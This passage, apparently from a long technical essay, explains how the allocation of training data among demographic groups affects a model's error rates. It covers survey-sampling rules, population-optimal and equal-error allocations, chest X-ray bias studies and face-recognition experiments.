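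Chen and colleagues tried this analysis on US census data, with a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. It missed 44.8% of high-earning women and 38.8% of high-earning men. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people cut this gap by 40%, so variance explained a good part of it. The fitted curves suggested that a gap of about 4 percentage points would remain with unlimited data. Among managers and executives, the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women but only 15.7% of high-earning men. They suggest that finer job categories might narrow that difference, which would mean improving the features rather than adding more people. In a test on book reviews, by contrast, they estimated that more reviews of books by the less represented gender could remove the whole gap.

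Variance is fairly easy to estimate by retraining on random subsets, but noise is not. As *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) explains, noise and bias are both defined in terms of the optimal classifier, which researchers usually don't have. On the census data, one method estimated the noise for men at 10% to 19% and another at 0.1% to 4%, so at least one of them must be wrong. Both methods gave men a higher upper limit than women, but I would not base a decision about data collection on either.

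### Variety within a group

A group whose members differ more from one another usually needs more examples. *Bias-inducing geometries* (Sarao Mannelli, Gerace and colleagues, 2022) studies this with an artificial problem simple enough to solve mathematically. Each person is a point in a space with many dimensions, and each group is a cloud of points with its own centre and spread. A straight boundary determines the correct labels in each group, and the two groups can have different boundaries. A single linear classifier learns from a sample of both groups. When the sample and the number of dimensions are both very large, a short set of equations gives the classifier's accuracy on each group, and simulations agree with the equations.

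When two groups have the same number of training examples and are otherwise alike, the classifier is equally accurate for both. If one group's examples are more spread out, equal counts produce lower accuracy for that group, and an unbiased classifier needs more data from it. A tightly clustered group can have the higher accuracy even with only 10% of the examples.

The groups' boundaries also matter. If they differ, one straight line can't fit both, and the compromise favours the larger group. If they are similar, training on everyone together helps the smaller group, provided the dataset isn't too small. It also helps the larger group at intermediate sizes, but not once that group has plenty of its own data.

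Sarao Mannelli and colleagues use drug testing as their example. Researchers often justified excluding women from trials by saying that changing hormone levels made women's results more variable. In the artificial problem, greater variability is a reason to include more women. The equations assume that each group's data form a round cloud with straight boundaries. Real data don't, so the equations can't be used to calculate how many more women a trial should recruit.

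### Measurements, labels and rare outcomes

Poorer measurements raise the lowest error a model can reach for a group. Petersen and colleagues mention that abdominal ultrasound gives lower-quality images of obese patients, and that some groups may get their scans on different equipment or at a different stage of disease. An unrecorded cause can also raise that minimum error for one group if it matters more in that group. Older patients, for instance, more often have several illnesses, which can complicate a prediction.

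Measurements that are equally poor for every group can still produce unequal errors. *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (2019) shows that random measurement error flattens the line a model fits, which pulls predictions towards the overall average. Suppose group A is 80% of the data with an average outcome of 40, and group B is 20% with an average of 60. The overall average is 44. If measurement error pulls every prediction halfway to 44, the average prediction is 42 for A, which is 2 too high, and 52 for B, which is 8 too low. More data measured in the same way won't change that.

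Label quality can vary between groups too. Petersen and colleagues cite a study of chest X-ray datasets that found the most label mistakes among the oldest patients.

Equal numbers of records are misleading when outcomes are rare. If a disease affects 10% of one group and 1% of another, 1,000 records from each contain 100 cases from the first and 10 from the second. A model may also learn to use group membership as a clue to the disease. *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models for photoacoustic tomography* tests this with an imaging method that combines light and ultrasound. Its classifiers learned from datasets in which the disease was equally common in both sexes, two or five times as common in one sex, or present only in men. Error rates can also differ between groups with similar outcome rates. In Chen and colleagues' intensive care data, 10.3% of Hispanic patients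 and 10.9% of Black patients died in hospital, yet the model's error rates for the two groups were very different.

### The chest X-ray dispute

Anatomy is the most contested explanation, and researchers have tested it most thoroughly on chest X-rays. In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (2020), Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues trained neural networks to recognize 14 diseases in public X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health. They varied the percentage of women in the training set from 0 to 100 in steps of 25, kept the number of cases of each disease the same for both sexes, and repeated the experiment with 20 random splits of 48,568 images.

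When one sex supplied only a quarter of the training images, average performance for that sex was significantly lower than with a balanced set. But a balanced set did about as well for each sex as a set of only that sex.

Petersen and colleagues point out that even models trained only on women did worse on women than on men for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and pleural thickening. They suggested that breast tissue might be responsible, since it partly hides the lungs in a frontal X-ray. If so, these diseases would be harder to detect in women's X-rays, and no split of the training data between women and men could fully equalize the results.

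Later in 2023, Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues, including two of the same researchers, tested that explanation in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*. They used the NIH collection and CheXpert, another large public dataset. Some patients had more than a hundred X-rays, so they kept one per patient, choosing an image that showed the disease where possible. They trained separate classifiers for each disease on sets with 0%, 50% or 100% women, used ten random splits, and tested on equal numbers of men and women.

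Pneumothorax classifiers did better on men in the NIH images, whatever the training mix, but better on women in CheXpert. A purely anatomical cause should have favoured the same sex in both datasets. The gap remained when the researchers cropped the lower two fifths of every image to remove the breasts. They also trained pneumothorax classifiers on one dataset and tested them on the other, and found large gaps only when the test images came from the NIH, regardless of the training dataset.

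This is good evidence that the datasets, rather than women's bodies, account for most of the gap, but it doesn't rule out an anatomical effect. Cropping also removes part of the lungs, and anatomy could have a modest effect in both datasets that something stronger outweighs in one. Weng and colleagues call their rejection of the anatomical explanation tentative and say the responsible factors are still unknown.

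Wrong labels may make one group harder to learn from. Software produced the labels from radiologists' reports, and it could turn "no change from previous" into "no finding" even if the previous X-ray showed disease. Chest drains may also contribute. Doctors use them to treat pneumothorax, so a drain in an X-ray often means the patient has already been diagnosed. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that in both datasets, classifiers did worse on pneumothorax patients without drains and on patients who had drains but no pneumothorax. If drains are more common among the male cases than the female ones, a classifier that relies on them will look better at diagnosing men.

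### Difficulty changes with the task

Which group is harder to learn from can depend on the task. *Higher performance for women than men in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease detection* reports the opposite of the NIH pneumothorax result, for a different disease and type of scan. The answer also depends on which errors are counted. Chen and colleagues' income model made more mistakes on men overall, but it missed a larger fraction of high-earning women.

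*No-Free-Fairness* (2026) shows mathematically that changing what the model has to predict can alter the difficulty for each group, even when the people and their recorded inputs stay the same. The training method can matter too. In *Time to Fake It* (2026), a study of deepfake detectors that learn tasks one after another, the pattern of disadvantage varied with the training method and the order of the tasks. Having a small share of the data did not fully explain this pattern.

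Some performance measures favor certain groups. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (Ferrante and Echeveste, 2024) gives the example of the Dice coefficient, which scores how well a program outlines an organ. It penalizes a missed pixel more heavily when the organ is small, so children can get lower scores than adults even if the outlines are equally good. The paper also describes how poor access to health care can make a group look easier to diagnose. People with poor access often have their first scan later, when the disease is more advanced and easier to see, so a model may score well on them without being any better at catching their disease early.

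How hard a group is to learn from therefore depends on the combination of group, task, model and measurement, and is not a trait of the people themselves. A developer who changes the scanner, the labels or the model has to measure the difficulty again.

### Difficulty and under-representation together

Claucich, Hooker and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness of Deep Ensembles*, varied difficulty and share of the training data together. They generated artificial data for "men" and "women" and made the women's task harder by flipping a random fraction of their training labels, from 0% to 50%. They varied the mix from all men to all women in steps of 10 percentage points.

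With no flipped labels, equal shares worked best. As the fraction of flipped labels rose, the best mix contained a larger share of women, and the mix with the smallest gap also had the highest overall accuracy. With 25% of the women's labels flipped, the gap was still 1.3 points smaller with equal shares than with a mix of 20% men and 80% women. With 40% flipped, the 20/80 mix had the smaller gap by 10.6 points.

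Random label mistakes support the case for unequal shares more than most difficulties do, because they average out and extra examples from women could repair much of the damage. If the women's outcomes had really been as unpredictable as the mislabelled data made them seem, the error rate for women would have stayed high however much data was added.

Claucich and colleagues then used two sets of real images, in which they could vary each group's share of the training data but not how hard the group was to learn. They defined the harder group as the one on which the model was less accurate after training on equal numbers of images from each.

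| Dataset and task | Harder group | Better mix than 50/50 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, recognizing blond hair | men | 80% men, 20% women | gap 3.4 points smaller, overall accuracy up 0.45% |
| CheXpert, recognizing lung opacity | women, by a small margin | 40% men, 60% women | smaller gap |

The researchers had selected equal numbers of blond and non-blond people of each sex, so the rarity of blond men in CelebA does not explain the first result. Equal shares were not the best choice in either case, even though the starting dataset was balanced.

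The paper also found that combining the answers of up to 20 separately trained models narrowed gaps and raised accuracy for both groups. This makes sense where variance is the problem, since combining models reduces variance. However, *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles* (2024) found that combining models can also make group fairness worse.

The main weakness of the real-image experiments is that they define difficulty as lower accuracy with equal counts, which could come from a large σ, a slow rate or a high floor. The three harder groups in the first table likewise all had an error of 12% at 1,600 examples. Claucich and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may also reflect differences in variety within the groups or the choice of model. They would prefer to measure how often experts get each case wrong, which would require datasets with labels from several experts.

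## Calculating how much data each group needs

A developer who knows how each group's error falls as data are added can calculate the best allocation for a given aim. The mathematics is older than machine learning. Statisticians developed it to decide how many people to interview in each part of a country.

### Neyman's rule for surveys

In *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, Jerzy Neyman (1934) considered surveys that divide a population into strata, such as districts or age groups, and draw a random sample from each. The surveyor wants one figure for the whole population, such as the average number of hours people work. To get it, the surveyor multiplies each stratum's average by the stratum's share of the population and adds up the results. Neyman asked how to divide a fixed number of interviews among the strata.

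Write γ for a stratum's population share, S for the standard deviation of the answers within it, and n for the number of interviews there. Leaving aside a correction for small populations, the variance of the final figure is the sum of γ²S²/n over all the strata. One more interview in a stratum reduces this by about γ²S²/n². If that reduction is larger in one stratum than in another, the surveyor should move an interview to the first. The best division is the one where no such move helps, and there

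n is proportional to γ × S.

A stratum should get more interviews if it is larger or if its members differ more from one another. If everyone in a stratum worked the same hours, one interview would be enough.

Suppose group A is 20% of the population and group B is 80%. Weekly hours have a variance of 90 in A (a standard deviation of about 9.5 hours) and 10 in B (about 3.2 hours). Population share times standard deviation (γ × S) is then 1.90 for A and 2.53 for B, so A should get 43% of the interviews, or 429 out of 1,000. The variance of the overall estimate is 0.0196, compared with 0.026 for proportional allocation. A proportional survey would need about 1,330 interviews to be as precise.

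Neyman used this kind of adjustment in a survey of the Polish working class, where the percentage of workers varied widely between districts. He advised against always skipping a stratum where only 5% of people were workers, because it could still contain many workers in total, and their family conditions might be very different.

He also warned that a wrong adjustment can be worse than none. A surveyor who swapped the two spreads above would interview only 77 people from A, and the variance would be 0.054, about twice that of proportional allocation. Neyman therefore recommended proportional sampling when the surveyor doesn't know in advance which characteristics the survey will be used to study. *TS-Neyman* (2026) discusses a related danger in model testing, where each label costs money. If the first few results from a stratum happen to vary a lot, a simple version of the rule can spend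 too much of the budget there.

Fienberg and Tanur (1995) report in *Reconsidering Neyman on Experimentation and Sampling* that the Russian statistician Alexander Tchouproff published the rule before Neyman, in 1923, and that Neyman did not credit him. They suggest that Neyman's paper had more influence because Tchouproff's work was abstract and far removed from practical surveys.

### The allocation with the lowest average error

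When a survey estimates one average, an overestimate for A can offset an underestimate for B. A model's mistakes don't offset each other in this way, since a person in A who gets a wrong answer is no better off if the model is right about someone in B. The model's average error is the sum of the group errors, each multiplied by the group's population share γ rather than by γ².

Rolf and colleagues use this to derive the population-optimal allocation, which gives the lowest average error over everyone the model serves. They start from the learning curve in the previous section, σ²n_g^(−p) + τ²n^(−q) + δ, whose first term is the error that only a group's own data can reduce. If the total n is fixed, the second and third terms are the same for every allocation. What remains to minimize is

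the sum over groups of γ_g σ_g² n_g^(−p)

An extra example from group g lowers this by about pγ_gσ_g²/n_g^(p+1). As in the survey, the best allocation makes this figure equal for all groups, since otherwise moving an example would help. Solving for n_g gives

share of group g = (γ_g σ_g²)^(1/(p+1)) ÷ (the sum of the same expression over all groups)

Neither the total nor the error floor δ appears in the result.

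The power 1/(p+1) is less than one, so the groups' shares of the data are closer together than their shares of the population. Take two equally hard groups that make up 20% and 80% of the population, with p = 1. The square roots of 0.2 and 0.8 are in the ratio 1 to 2, so the small group should supply a third of the data. With p = 1/2, it should supply 28%.

A small group should get more than its population share of the data even when the goal is only to minimize average error. Suppose the data is allocated proportionally, with 200 examples from A and 800 from B. A's error counts a quarter as much as B's in the average. But A also has a quarter as many examples, so with p = 1, one more example from A lowers A's error 16 times as much as one more from B lowers B's. The next example from A therefore reduces average error four times as much as the next one from B.

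Rolf and colleagues prove this for any number of equally hard groups. With K groups, any group that makes up 1/K or less of the population should get at least its population share of the data. A larger group can also get more than its population share. For example, if four groups make up 68%, 30%, 1% and 1% of the population and p = 1, their best shares of the data are about 52%, 35%, 6% and 6%.

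This weakens the common excuse that a dataset needs little data from minorities because they barely affect the overall result. The excuse holds only if the smaller group is also much easier to learn. If a group makes up 20% of the population and p = 1, its best share of the training data falls below 20% only when its σ² is less than a quarter of the other group's.

The same paper also arrives at Neyman's rule, but for estimating the average loss of a model that is already fixed. A developer who wants one precise figure for overall error would therefore use Neyman's rule for the test set and the population-optimal formula for the training set.

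### Four ways to divide 1,000 examples

This example uses groups A and B from the survey again, but 90/n_A and 10/n_B are now the fractions of people in A and B for whom a model gives the wrong answer. So σ² is 90 for A and 10 for B, p is 1, and there is no floor or transfer. The developer has 1,000 training examples to divide between the groups. The last column shows how many mistakes the model would make on 10,000 people, of whom 2,000 belong to A and 8,000 to B.

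| Allocation | Examples from A, B | Error on A | Error on B | Average error | Mistakes on A + B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 200, 800 | 0.45 | 0.0125 | 0.10 | 900 + 100 |
| Equal | 500, 500 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.052 | 360 + 160 |
| Population-optimal | 600, 400 | 0.15 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 300 + 200 |
| Equal-error | 900, 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 200 + 800 |

Moving from proportional to equal allocation reduces mistakes for A by 540 and adds 60 for B. Most people would probably accept that trade-off, even though B is the larger group. Moving from equal to population-optimal allocation reduces mistakes for A by another 60 and adds 40 for B, so the total falls by only 20.

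The last step is much harder to defend. It leads to 100 fewer mistakes on A but 600 more on B. The total is back to 1,000, the same as under proportional allocation, but now most of the mistakes affect B.

Each allocation is the best one if a mistake on A matters w times as much as a mistake on B, for some value of w. In the formula, wγ_A then replaces γ_A. The value of w is 1 for the population-optimal allocation, 36 for the equal-error allocation, 4/9 for equal allocation, and 1/36 for proportional allocation. Even a developer who gives each group the same number of examples is therefore acting as if mistakes on A mattered less than mistakes on B.

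A developer who gives extra weight to people the model serves badly can reasonably give group A more than 60% of the examples. For instance, a weight of 4 gives A 75% of the examples and results in errors of 0.12 for A and 0.04 for B. Only a very strong preference for A would justify giving it 90%.

Any share for A between 45% and 73% keeps the average error within 10% of its minimum. As A's share rises across that range, A's error falls from 0.20 to 0.12 and B's doubles from 0.018 to 0.037. A developer can therefore choose how to divide the errors between the groups without raising the average much.

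Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, also found a range of training mixes over which accuracy barely changes, in a more complicated setting. Their four subgroups combine the correct label with a second attribute, such as a waterbird photographed against a land background. They modelled the features as bell-shaped distributions and calculated the accuracy of the best linear classifier for 117,649 training mixes. On a balanced test set, the classifier trained on equal shares had an accuracy of 0.921, and a tenth of all the mixes reached at least 0.918. They also found that moving straight towards balance is often not the quickest way to improve an unbalanced training set.

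### Adding an error floor

Now suppose that poor measurements give group A an error floor of 0.12, so that its error is 0.12 + 90/n_A. The population-optimal allocation is still 600 and 400, because the floor adds the same amount to A's error whatever the developer does. For equal errors, the developer has to solve

0.12 + 90/n_A = 10/(1,000 − n_A)

which gives about 953 examples from A and 47 from B.

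| Allocation | Examples from A, B | Error on A | Error on B | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population-optimal | 600, 400 | 0.27 | 0.025 | 0.074 |
| No group above 0.25 | 693, 307 | 0.25 | 0.033 | 0.076 |
| Equal-error if there were no floor | 900, 100 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.124 |
| Equal-error with the floor | 953, 47 | 0.214 | 0.214 | 0.214 |

Compared with the 900/100 split, equalizing the errors lowers A's error by less than 0.01 and more than doubles B's. Out of 10,000 people, A has 11 fewer mistakes and B has 915 more. This is very close to pure levelling down, though A does gain slightly.

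More data makes the problem worse. B's error has to stay above 0.12 to match A's, so B can never have more than 83 examples. With a total of 100,000 examples, the developer would have to use about 99,917 from A and 83 from B, and both groups would have an error of about 0.121. Under the population-optimal allocation, A's error would be only slightly higher, at 0.1215, and B's would be 0.00025.

Maximin here means minimizing the worst-group error, which is the error of the worst-served group. It picks the same split as the equal-error rule because each extra example still lowers A's error slightly, and maximin ignores how much B loses, as Sen complained.

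Setting an upper limit on each group's error avoids most of the damage. In the second row of the table, requiring an error of at most 0.25 for both groups raises the average error only from 0.074 to 0.076. But no allocation can meet a limit below about 0.21, so to get below that the developer would have to improve A's measurements instead.

### Costs

The calculation so far assumes that every example costs the same. If an example from group g costs c_g and the budget is fixed, the developer should compare the gains per unit of money. The best number of examples from each group is then proportional to (γ_gσ_g²/c_g)^(1/(p+1)).

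In the version without a floor, if an example from A costs 4 units and one from B costs 1, a budget of 1,000 units gives the lowest average error with about 188 examples from A and 250 from B. A's share of the examples drops from 60% to 43%, but its share of the spending rises to 75%. An auditor could judge this as generous to A or not, depending on which share they look at.

When the aim is to estimate one population average, differences in cost can also make it worthwhile to use a sample that doesn't match the population. *Learning from Biased and Costly Data Sources* (Harding, Singh and Kandasamy, 2026) gives an example in which a researcher has $1,000 to estimate the average body mass index of adults in a state where 25% are physically active. A measurement costs $2 at a rural clinic whose patients match the state and $1 at an urban clinic where 80% are active. The researcher learns whether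 a person is active only after paying for the measurement.

Spending the whole budget at the rural clinic gives 500 measurements with the right mix of people. Harding and colleagues calculate that taking 424 measurements there and 152 at the urban clinic is better. About 40% of the people measured are then active, so a plain average would be misleading. The researcher has to average each group separately and weight the results by the state's proportions.

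The measure of a plan is its effective sample size, which is one divided by the sum of γ²/n over the groups. This is 500 for the rural clinic alone, about 346 for the urban clinic alone, and about 529 for the best combination. The best combination is a modest improvement of about 6% over matching the population.

If the aim is instead to estimate each group's average equally well, the method treats the groups as if they were equally large in the population. When measuring a person costs the same in every group, the groups are equally variable, and researchers can freely choose whom to measure, this means measuring the same number of people from each group. Equal allocation is therefore right for some statistical aims, but not for minimizing average error.

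### Transfer between groups

In the examples with groups A and B, the formula always gives each group some data, because a group with none would have an enormous error. With transfer, a group can do without any data of its own. This happens in the deforestation example from Cai and colleagues, where labels cost double in country 3, foreign images count as 0.3 and country 2's own images count as 0.5. The table shows each country's performance under two of the allocations.

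| Country | Equal allocation (200 from each) | Best average (500, 0, 0, 500) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | √(200 + 0.3 × 600) = √380 = 19.5 | √(500 + 0.3 × 500) = √650 = 25.5 |
| 2 | √(0.5 × 200 + 0.3 × 600) = √280 = 16.7 | √(0.3 × 1,000) = √300 = 17.3 |
| 3 | √(200 + 0.3 × 600) = √380 = 19.5 | √(0.3 × 1,000) = √300 = 17.3 |
| 4 | √(200 + 0.3 × 600) = √380 = 19.5 | √(500 + 0.3 × 500) = √650 = 25.5 |

Country 2, the slow learner, gives up 200 of its own images that counted as 100 and gains 400 foreign images that count as 120. Country 3 loses from the same change because its own images counted for twice as much as Country 2's did.

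The researcher can check that countries 2 and 3 should get nothing by calculating how much one more image from each country would add to the four performances combined, starting from the split in the right-hand column. An image from country 1 or 4 would add 0.043, and one from country 2 would add 0.035. An image from country 3 would add the most, 0.049, but it costs 2 units, so it would add only 0.025 per unit of money. If labels in country 3 cost less than about 1.15 units each, the researcher should buy some there.

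Under the equal-performance allocation, countries 1 and 2 each have an effective number of about 353 images (133 + 0.3 × 733 for country 1 and 0.5 × 467 + 0.3 × 400 for country 2). Compared with the allocation that gives the best average, countries 2 and 3 gain 1.5 points each, and countries 1 and 4 lose 6.7 each.

Suppose that images from one country did not improve scores in any other. To maximize the average score, the researcher would then take about 333 images from country 1, 167 from country 2, 83 from country 3 and 333 from country 4. Country 2 would score 9.1, compared with 10.0 under equal allocation. Maximizing the average therefore helps the slow learner when transfer is strong but hurts it when there is none.

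Country 2 gets less data than country 1 because it is hard to learn, while group A in the earlier example gets more than group B. The allocations differ because, when A and B have the same number of examples, each new example lowers A's error nine times as much as B's, whereas country 2 gains less from its own images than country 1 does from its own.

### When the assumptions fail

The two-group results assume that the developer knows the learning curves, but in practice the developer has to estimate them, usually from a pilot sample. Suppose group A's error is really 90/n_A, but the developer believes it is 40/n_A. The population-optimal formula then recommends 500 examples from each group, which raises the average error only from 0.050 to 0.052. The mistake matters more if the developer is aiming for equal errors. The developer would then choose 800 examples from A and 200 from B, which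 gives A an error of 0.11, more than twice B's 0.05.

The curves also apply only above some minimum number of examples. For instance, 90/n_A predicts an error above 100% when A has fewer than 90 examples. Rolf and colleagues assume their formula only for groups above a minimum size, so it can't be used to decide how to treat a group with a few dozen records.

The formula also assumes that a group's data affect only that group's error, apart from a general benefit that depends on the total amount of data. This is reasonable if each group has its own model or its own part of a model, but it can fail when a single simple model has to serve everyone. US lenders are often in this position, because the usual reading of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act rules out separate models for different groups.

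Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, study this case for linear models with two groups. The developer chooses how much weight to give each group's error, and wants to get as close as possible to the best shared model for those weights. If the developer already knows how each group's characteristics are distributed, a good rule is approximately

n_A/n_B = (weight of A × noise in A) ÷ (weight of B × noise in B)

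multiplied by a correction if characteristics vary more in one group than in the other. "Noise" here means the standard deviation of the part of the outcome that the characteristics don't predict.

This closely resembles Neyman's rule. The shared model combines estimates from the two groups' data, so their errors can offset each other as they do in a survey. If the weights are 0.2 and 0.8, A's noise is three times B's, and characteristics vary equally in both groups, then A should supply 43% of the data. The same figures gave 60% with separate curves.

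If the two groups are also equally noisy, A should supply exactly 20% of the data, which is its population share. So the argument that a small group should supply more than its population share, even when only the average counts, doesn't hold for every kind of model.

The answer changes again when the developer has to learn the distribution of characteristics from the same data. This adds an error that grows with the difference between the best models for each group. Fallah and colleagues find that if this difference is large, the developer should sample the groups more evenly, even when the weights favour one of them.

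They also show that when the distribution of characteristics is known and varies in the same way in both groups, limited data raises both groups' expected error by the same amount, however many examples each group supplied. Collecting more data from A then improves the shared model for everyone, not for A in particular.

If group membership is irrelevant to the prediction and the model reflects this, σ is zero for every group and every allocation gives the same average error. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) reports real datasets in which a group's share of the training data made little difference to performance on that group.

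Finally, the population-optimal formula requires every group to have the same exponent p, but in the curves that Rolf and colleagues fitted to real data, the exponents often differ between groups. For predicting income, the exponent was 0.018 for women and 0.21 for men. They conclude that letting the parameters differ by group is more realistic.

When exponents differ, the best shares depend on the size of the dataset. Suppose group A's error is 3/√n_A, so that its exponent is 1/2, while B's is still 10/n_B. The lowest average error then requires the following shares:

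| Total examples | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best share for A | 47% | 63% | 76% |

A's share rises because B's error soon becomes so small that more data can hardly improve it, while A's is still falling slowly.

The best mixture of text for training a language model can also change with the total amount of data. *AutoScale* (2024) gives an example in which the best split between two kinds of data is 100 and 100 at a total of 200, then 300 and 200 at a total of 500. Each step triples the first amount and doubles the second, so the next split is 900 and 400, and the first kind's share has risen from 50% to 69%. According to *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025), whether the best mixture changes with scale depends on which formula the researcher assumes for the learning curves. Two formulas that fit a small experiment equally well could therefore give different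 shares for the full dataset.

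## Equal and unequal training sets in face recognition

Face recognition offers a direct test of these calculations because researchers have built large training sets with equal numbers of people from each group and then varied the mix. Equal shares gave smaller gaps between groups than mostly Caucasian training sets, but some mixes with extra African faces did better still.

Most of the experiments use face verification, in which a model decides whether two photographs show the same person. (*Gender Shades* tested a different task, labelling faces as male or female.) The model turns each photograph into a list of numbers, compares the two lists, and reports a match if they are similar enough to pass a threshold. It learns to tell thousands of known people apart during training, and is then tested on people who were not in the training data.

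The main training set is BUPT-Balancedface, which has about 1.3 million photographs of 28,000 people, with 7,000 people in each of four groups labelled African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian. Its creators also released BUPT-Globalface. *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories* (Neto, Damer and colleagues, 2025) describes Globalface as having roughly the ethnic mix of the world's population. Balancedface is therefore close to an equal allocation, and Globalface to a proportional one. The usual test is Racial Faces in the Wild (RFW), which has 6,000 pairs of photographs from each group. Half the pairs show the same person, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

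### Eighty-nine training sets

In *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021) asked whether equal shares give the most equal results. They drew 89 training sets from BUPT-Balancedface, each with 5,000 people and 18 photographs per person, so that only the mix of groups changed. They measured bias as the variance of the four groups' accuracies, which is zero when the model is equally accurate for all four. The table shows six of the 89 results for ArcFace, the most accurate of the methods they used. It lists the groups in the order African, Asian, Caucasian, Indian.

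| Shares of the training set | Accuracy on each group (%) | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 71.68, 71.70, 80.68, 75.25 | 74.83 | 13.53 |
| 30%, 23%, 23%, 23% | 73.00, 71.77, 79.32, 75.15 | 74.81 | 8.24 |
| 60%, 13%, 13%, 13% | 75.97, 72.05, 80.73, 75.82 | 76.14 | 9.49 |
| 13%, 13%, 60%, 13% | 70.78, 72.17, 82.45, 75.57 | 75.24 | 20.35 |
| 50%, 0%, 50%, 0% | 76.38, 72.90, 83.68, 77.10 | 77.52 | 15.20 |
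| 25%, 75%, 0%, 0% | 71.52, 70.15, 72.05, 70.43 | 71.04 | 0.60 |

Gwilliam and colleagues emphasized the first two rows most. Raising the African share from 25% to 30% left mean accuracy almost unchanged and cut the variance by 39%. But accuracy on African faces rose by only 1.3 points, while accuracy on Caucasian faces, the best-served group, fell by 1.4. If Caucasian accuracy had stayed at 80.68%, the variance would have been 11.66, so its decline accounts for about two thirds of the reduction in variance.

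Even that may overstate the effect, because each of the 89 results seems to come from a single training run. Gwilliam and colleagues do not report the number of runs, but each group's accuracy corresponds to a whole number of correct pairs out of 6,000, which an average over several runs usually would not. The variance is also very sensitive to chance differences in accuracy. With equal shares, a one-point drop in Caucasian accuracy would lower the variance by about 2.7.

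Results for similar training sets vary irregularly, as one would expect from single runs. In the sets below, Asian and Caucasian people each make up about 23%, and the African share rises as the Indian share falls.

| African share | 23% | 25% | 27% | 28% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 10.53 | 13.26 | 10.44 | 12.16 | 8.24 |

Nothing about face recognition would explain why shares of 25% and 28% should be worse than 27%. Of the 22 unequal training sets closest to equal shares, 21 had a lower variance than the equal one, and the average for the 22 was 11.4. One of those 21 had 30% Caucasian faces and a variance of 11.40, although extra Caucasian faces should widen the gap. The run with equal shares seems to have been unlucky, and the run with 30% African faces seems to have been lucky. With a second model, VGGFace2, the same change in shares did not narrow the gap (10.93 before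 and 10.98 after).

The larger changes are more convincing. With 60% African faces, accuracy on African faces rose by 4.3 points and did not fall for any other group. When Gwilliam and colleagues repeated a related ArcFace experiment five times, the results for each group typically varied by only 0.2 to 0.7 points, so chance is unlikely to explain a gain that large. The pattern was the same but weaker with VGGFace2, where accuracy on African faces rose by 1.7 points, Caucasian accuracy fell by 0.2, and the variance dropped from 10.93 to 7.18.

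The last two rows of the first table show why variance alone is a poor guide. A training set of only African and Caucasian people was better than equal shares for all four groups, including the two with no training examples, yet its variance was higher. Of the 89 training sets, the one with the lowest variance was 25% African and 75% Asian, and it was worse than equal shares for every group. Caucasian accuracy was 8.6 points lower and Indian accuracy 4.8 points lower. A developer who only minimized variance would have chosen this set, a clear case of levelling down.

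### Training on one group at a time

Gwilliam and colleagues also trained models on all 7,000 people from a single group. These are the ArcFace accuracies, averaged over five runs:

| Trained on | African faces | Asian faces | Caucasian faces | Indian faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African | 85.5% | 75.0% | 82.4% | 80.9% |
| Asian | 58.6% | 71.8% | 68.7% | 66.5% |
| Caucasian | 71.5% | 76.4% | 89.1% | 81.2% |
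| Indian | 61.2% | 68.5% | 73.7% | 75.8% |

Models trained on African or Caucasian faces recognized Asian faces better than models trained on Asian faces did. The same was true of Indian faces, and both results held for all four training methods in the study. The Asian and Caucasian training sets each had about 326,000 photographs, so a shortage of data can't explain the Asian result.

Transfer between groups was therefore strong but lopsided. The group the training images came from mattered a great deal, whereas Cai and colleagues assumed in their deforestation example that images from all foreign countries were equally useful. A model trained on Asian faces was right about African faces only 58.6% of the time, not much better than guessing.

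Asian faces are not necessarily poor training material in general. Gwilliam and colleagues measured how much of each photograph the face takes up. The four groups were similar in the test set, but in the training set Asian and Indian faces tended to fill more of the picture than African and Caucasian ones. A model trained mostly on close-ups may cope less well with test photographs taken from further away. Gwilliam and colleagues suggest this only as a possible contributor. If it is the main cause, Asian people would benefit less from more training photographs of the same kind than from ones that resemble the test photographs.

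A further experiment compared adding photographs of people already in the training set with adding new people. The starting set had 2,500 people from each group and ten photographs of each person. Gwilliam and colleagues then added 12,500 photographs to one group, either as five more of each existing person or as ten each of 1,250 new people. In all but one combination of training and test group, adding photographs of existing people raised accuracy more than adding new people did. Ten photographs per person is not many, so this advantage might disappear in a set that started with more. Still, a developer who equalizes the number of people in each group can leave a large difference in how well the dataset covers each person.

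### Larger datasets without balance

The accuracies of around 75% in these experiments are low because each training set had only 90,000 photographs. Models trained on millions of photographs now score above 98% on the same test, and the largest datasets are not balanced. Bultygov, Seliutin and colleagues (2026), in *DenseFace*, compared models trained on large, unbalanced datasets with models trained on BUPT-Balancedface. They measured the spread of the four accuracies by their standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance.

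The best model in the comparison was trained on WebFace12M, an unbalanced set of about 12 million photographs. Its mean accuracy was 98.88% and its spread was 0.34 points. The most accurate model trained on the balanced set, a network with the same number of layers, had a mean of 96.78% and a spread of 0.71. Models trained on other unbalanced datasets had spreads of 0.53 to 0.67, within the balanced models' range of 0.49 to 0.94.

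WebFace12M has about nine times as many photographs as BUPT-Balancedface, so this does not show that imbalance is harmless. Even a group with a small share of WebFace12M can have more examples there than in BUPT-Balancedface. The spread also tends to shrink as every group's accuracy gets close to 100%. In relative terms, the WebFace12M model's errors were less even across groups. Its highest group error was 2.5 times its lowest (1.45% against 0.57%), compared with 1.8 times for the balanced model (4.35% against 2.40%).

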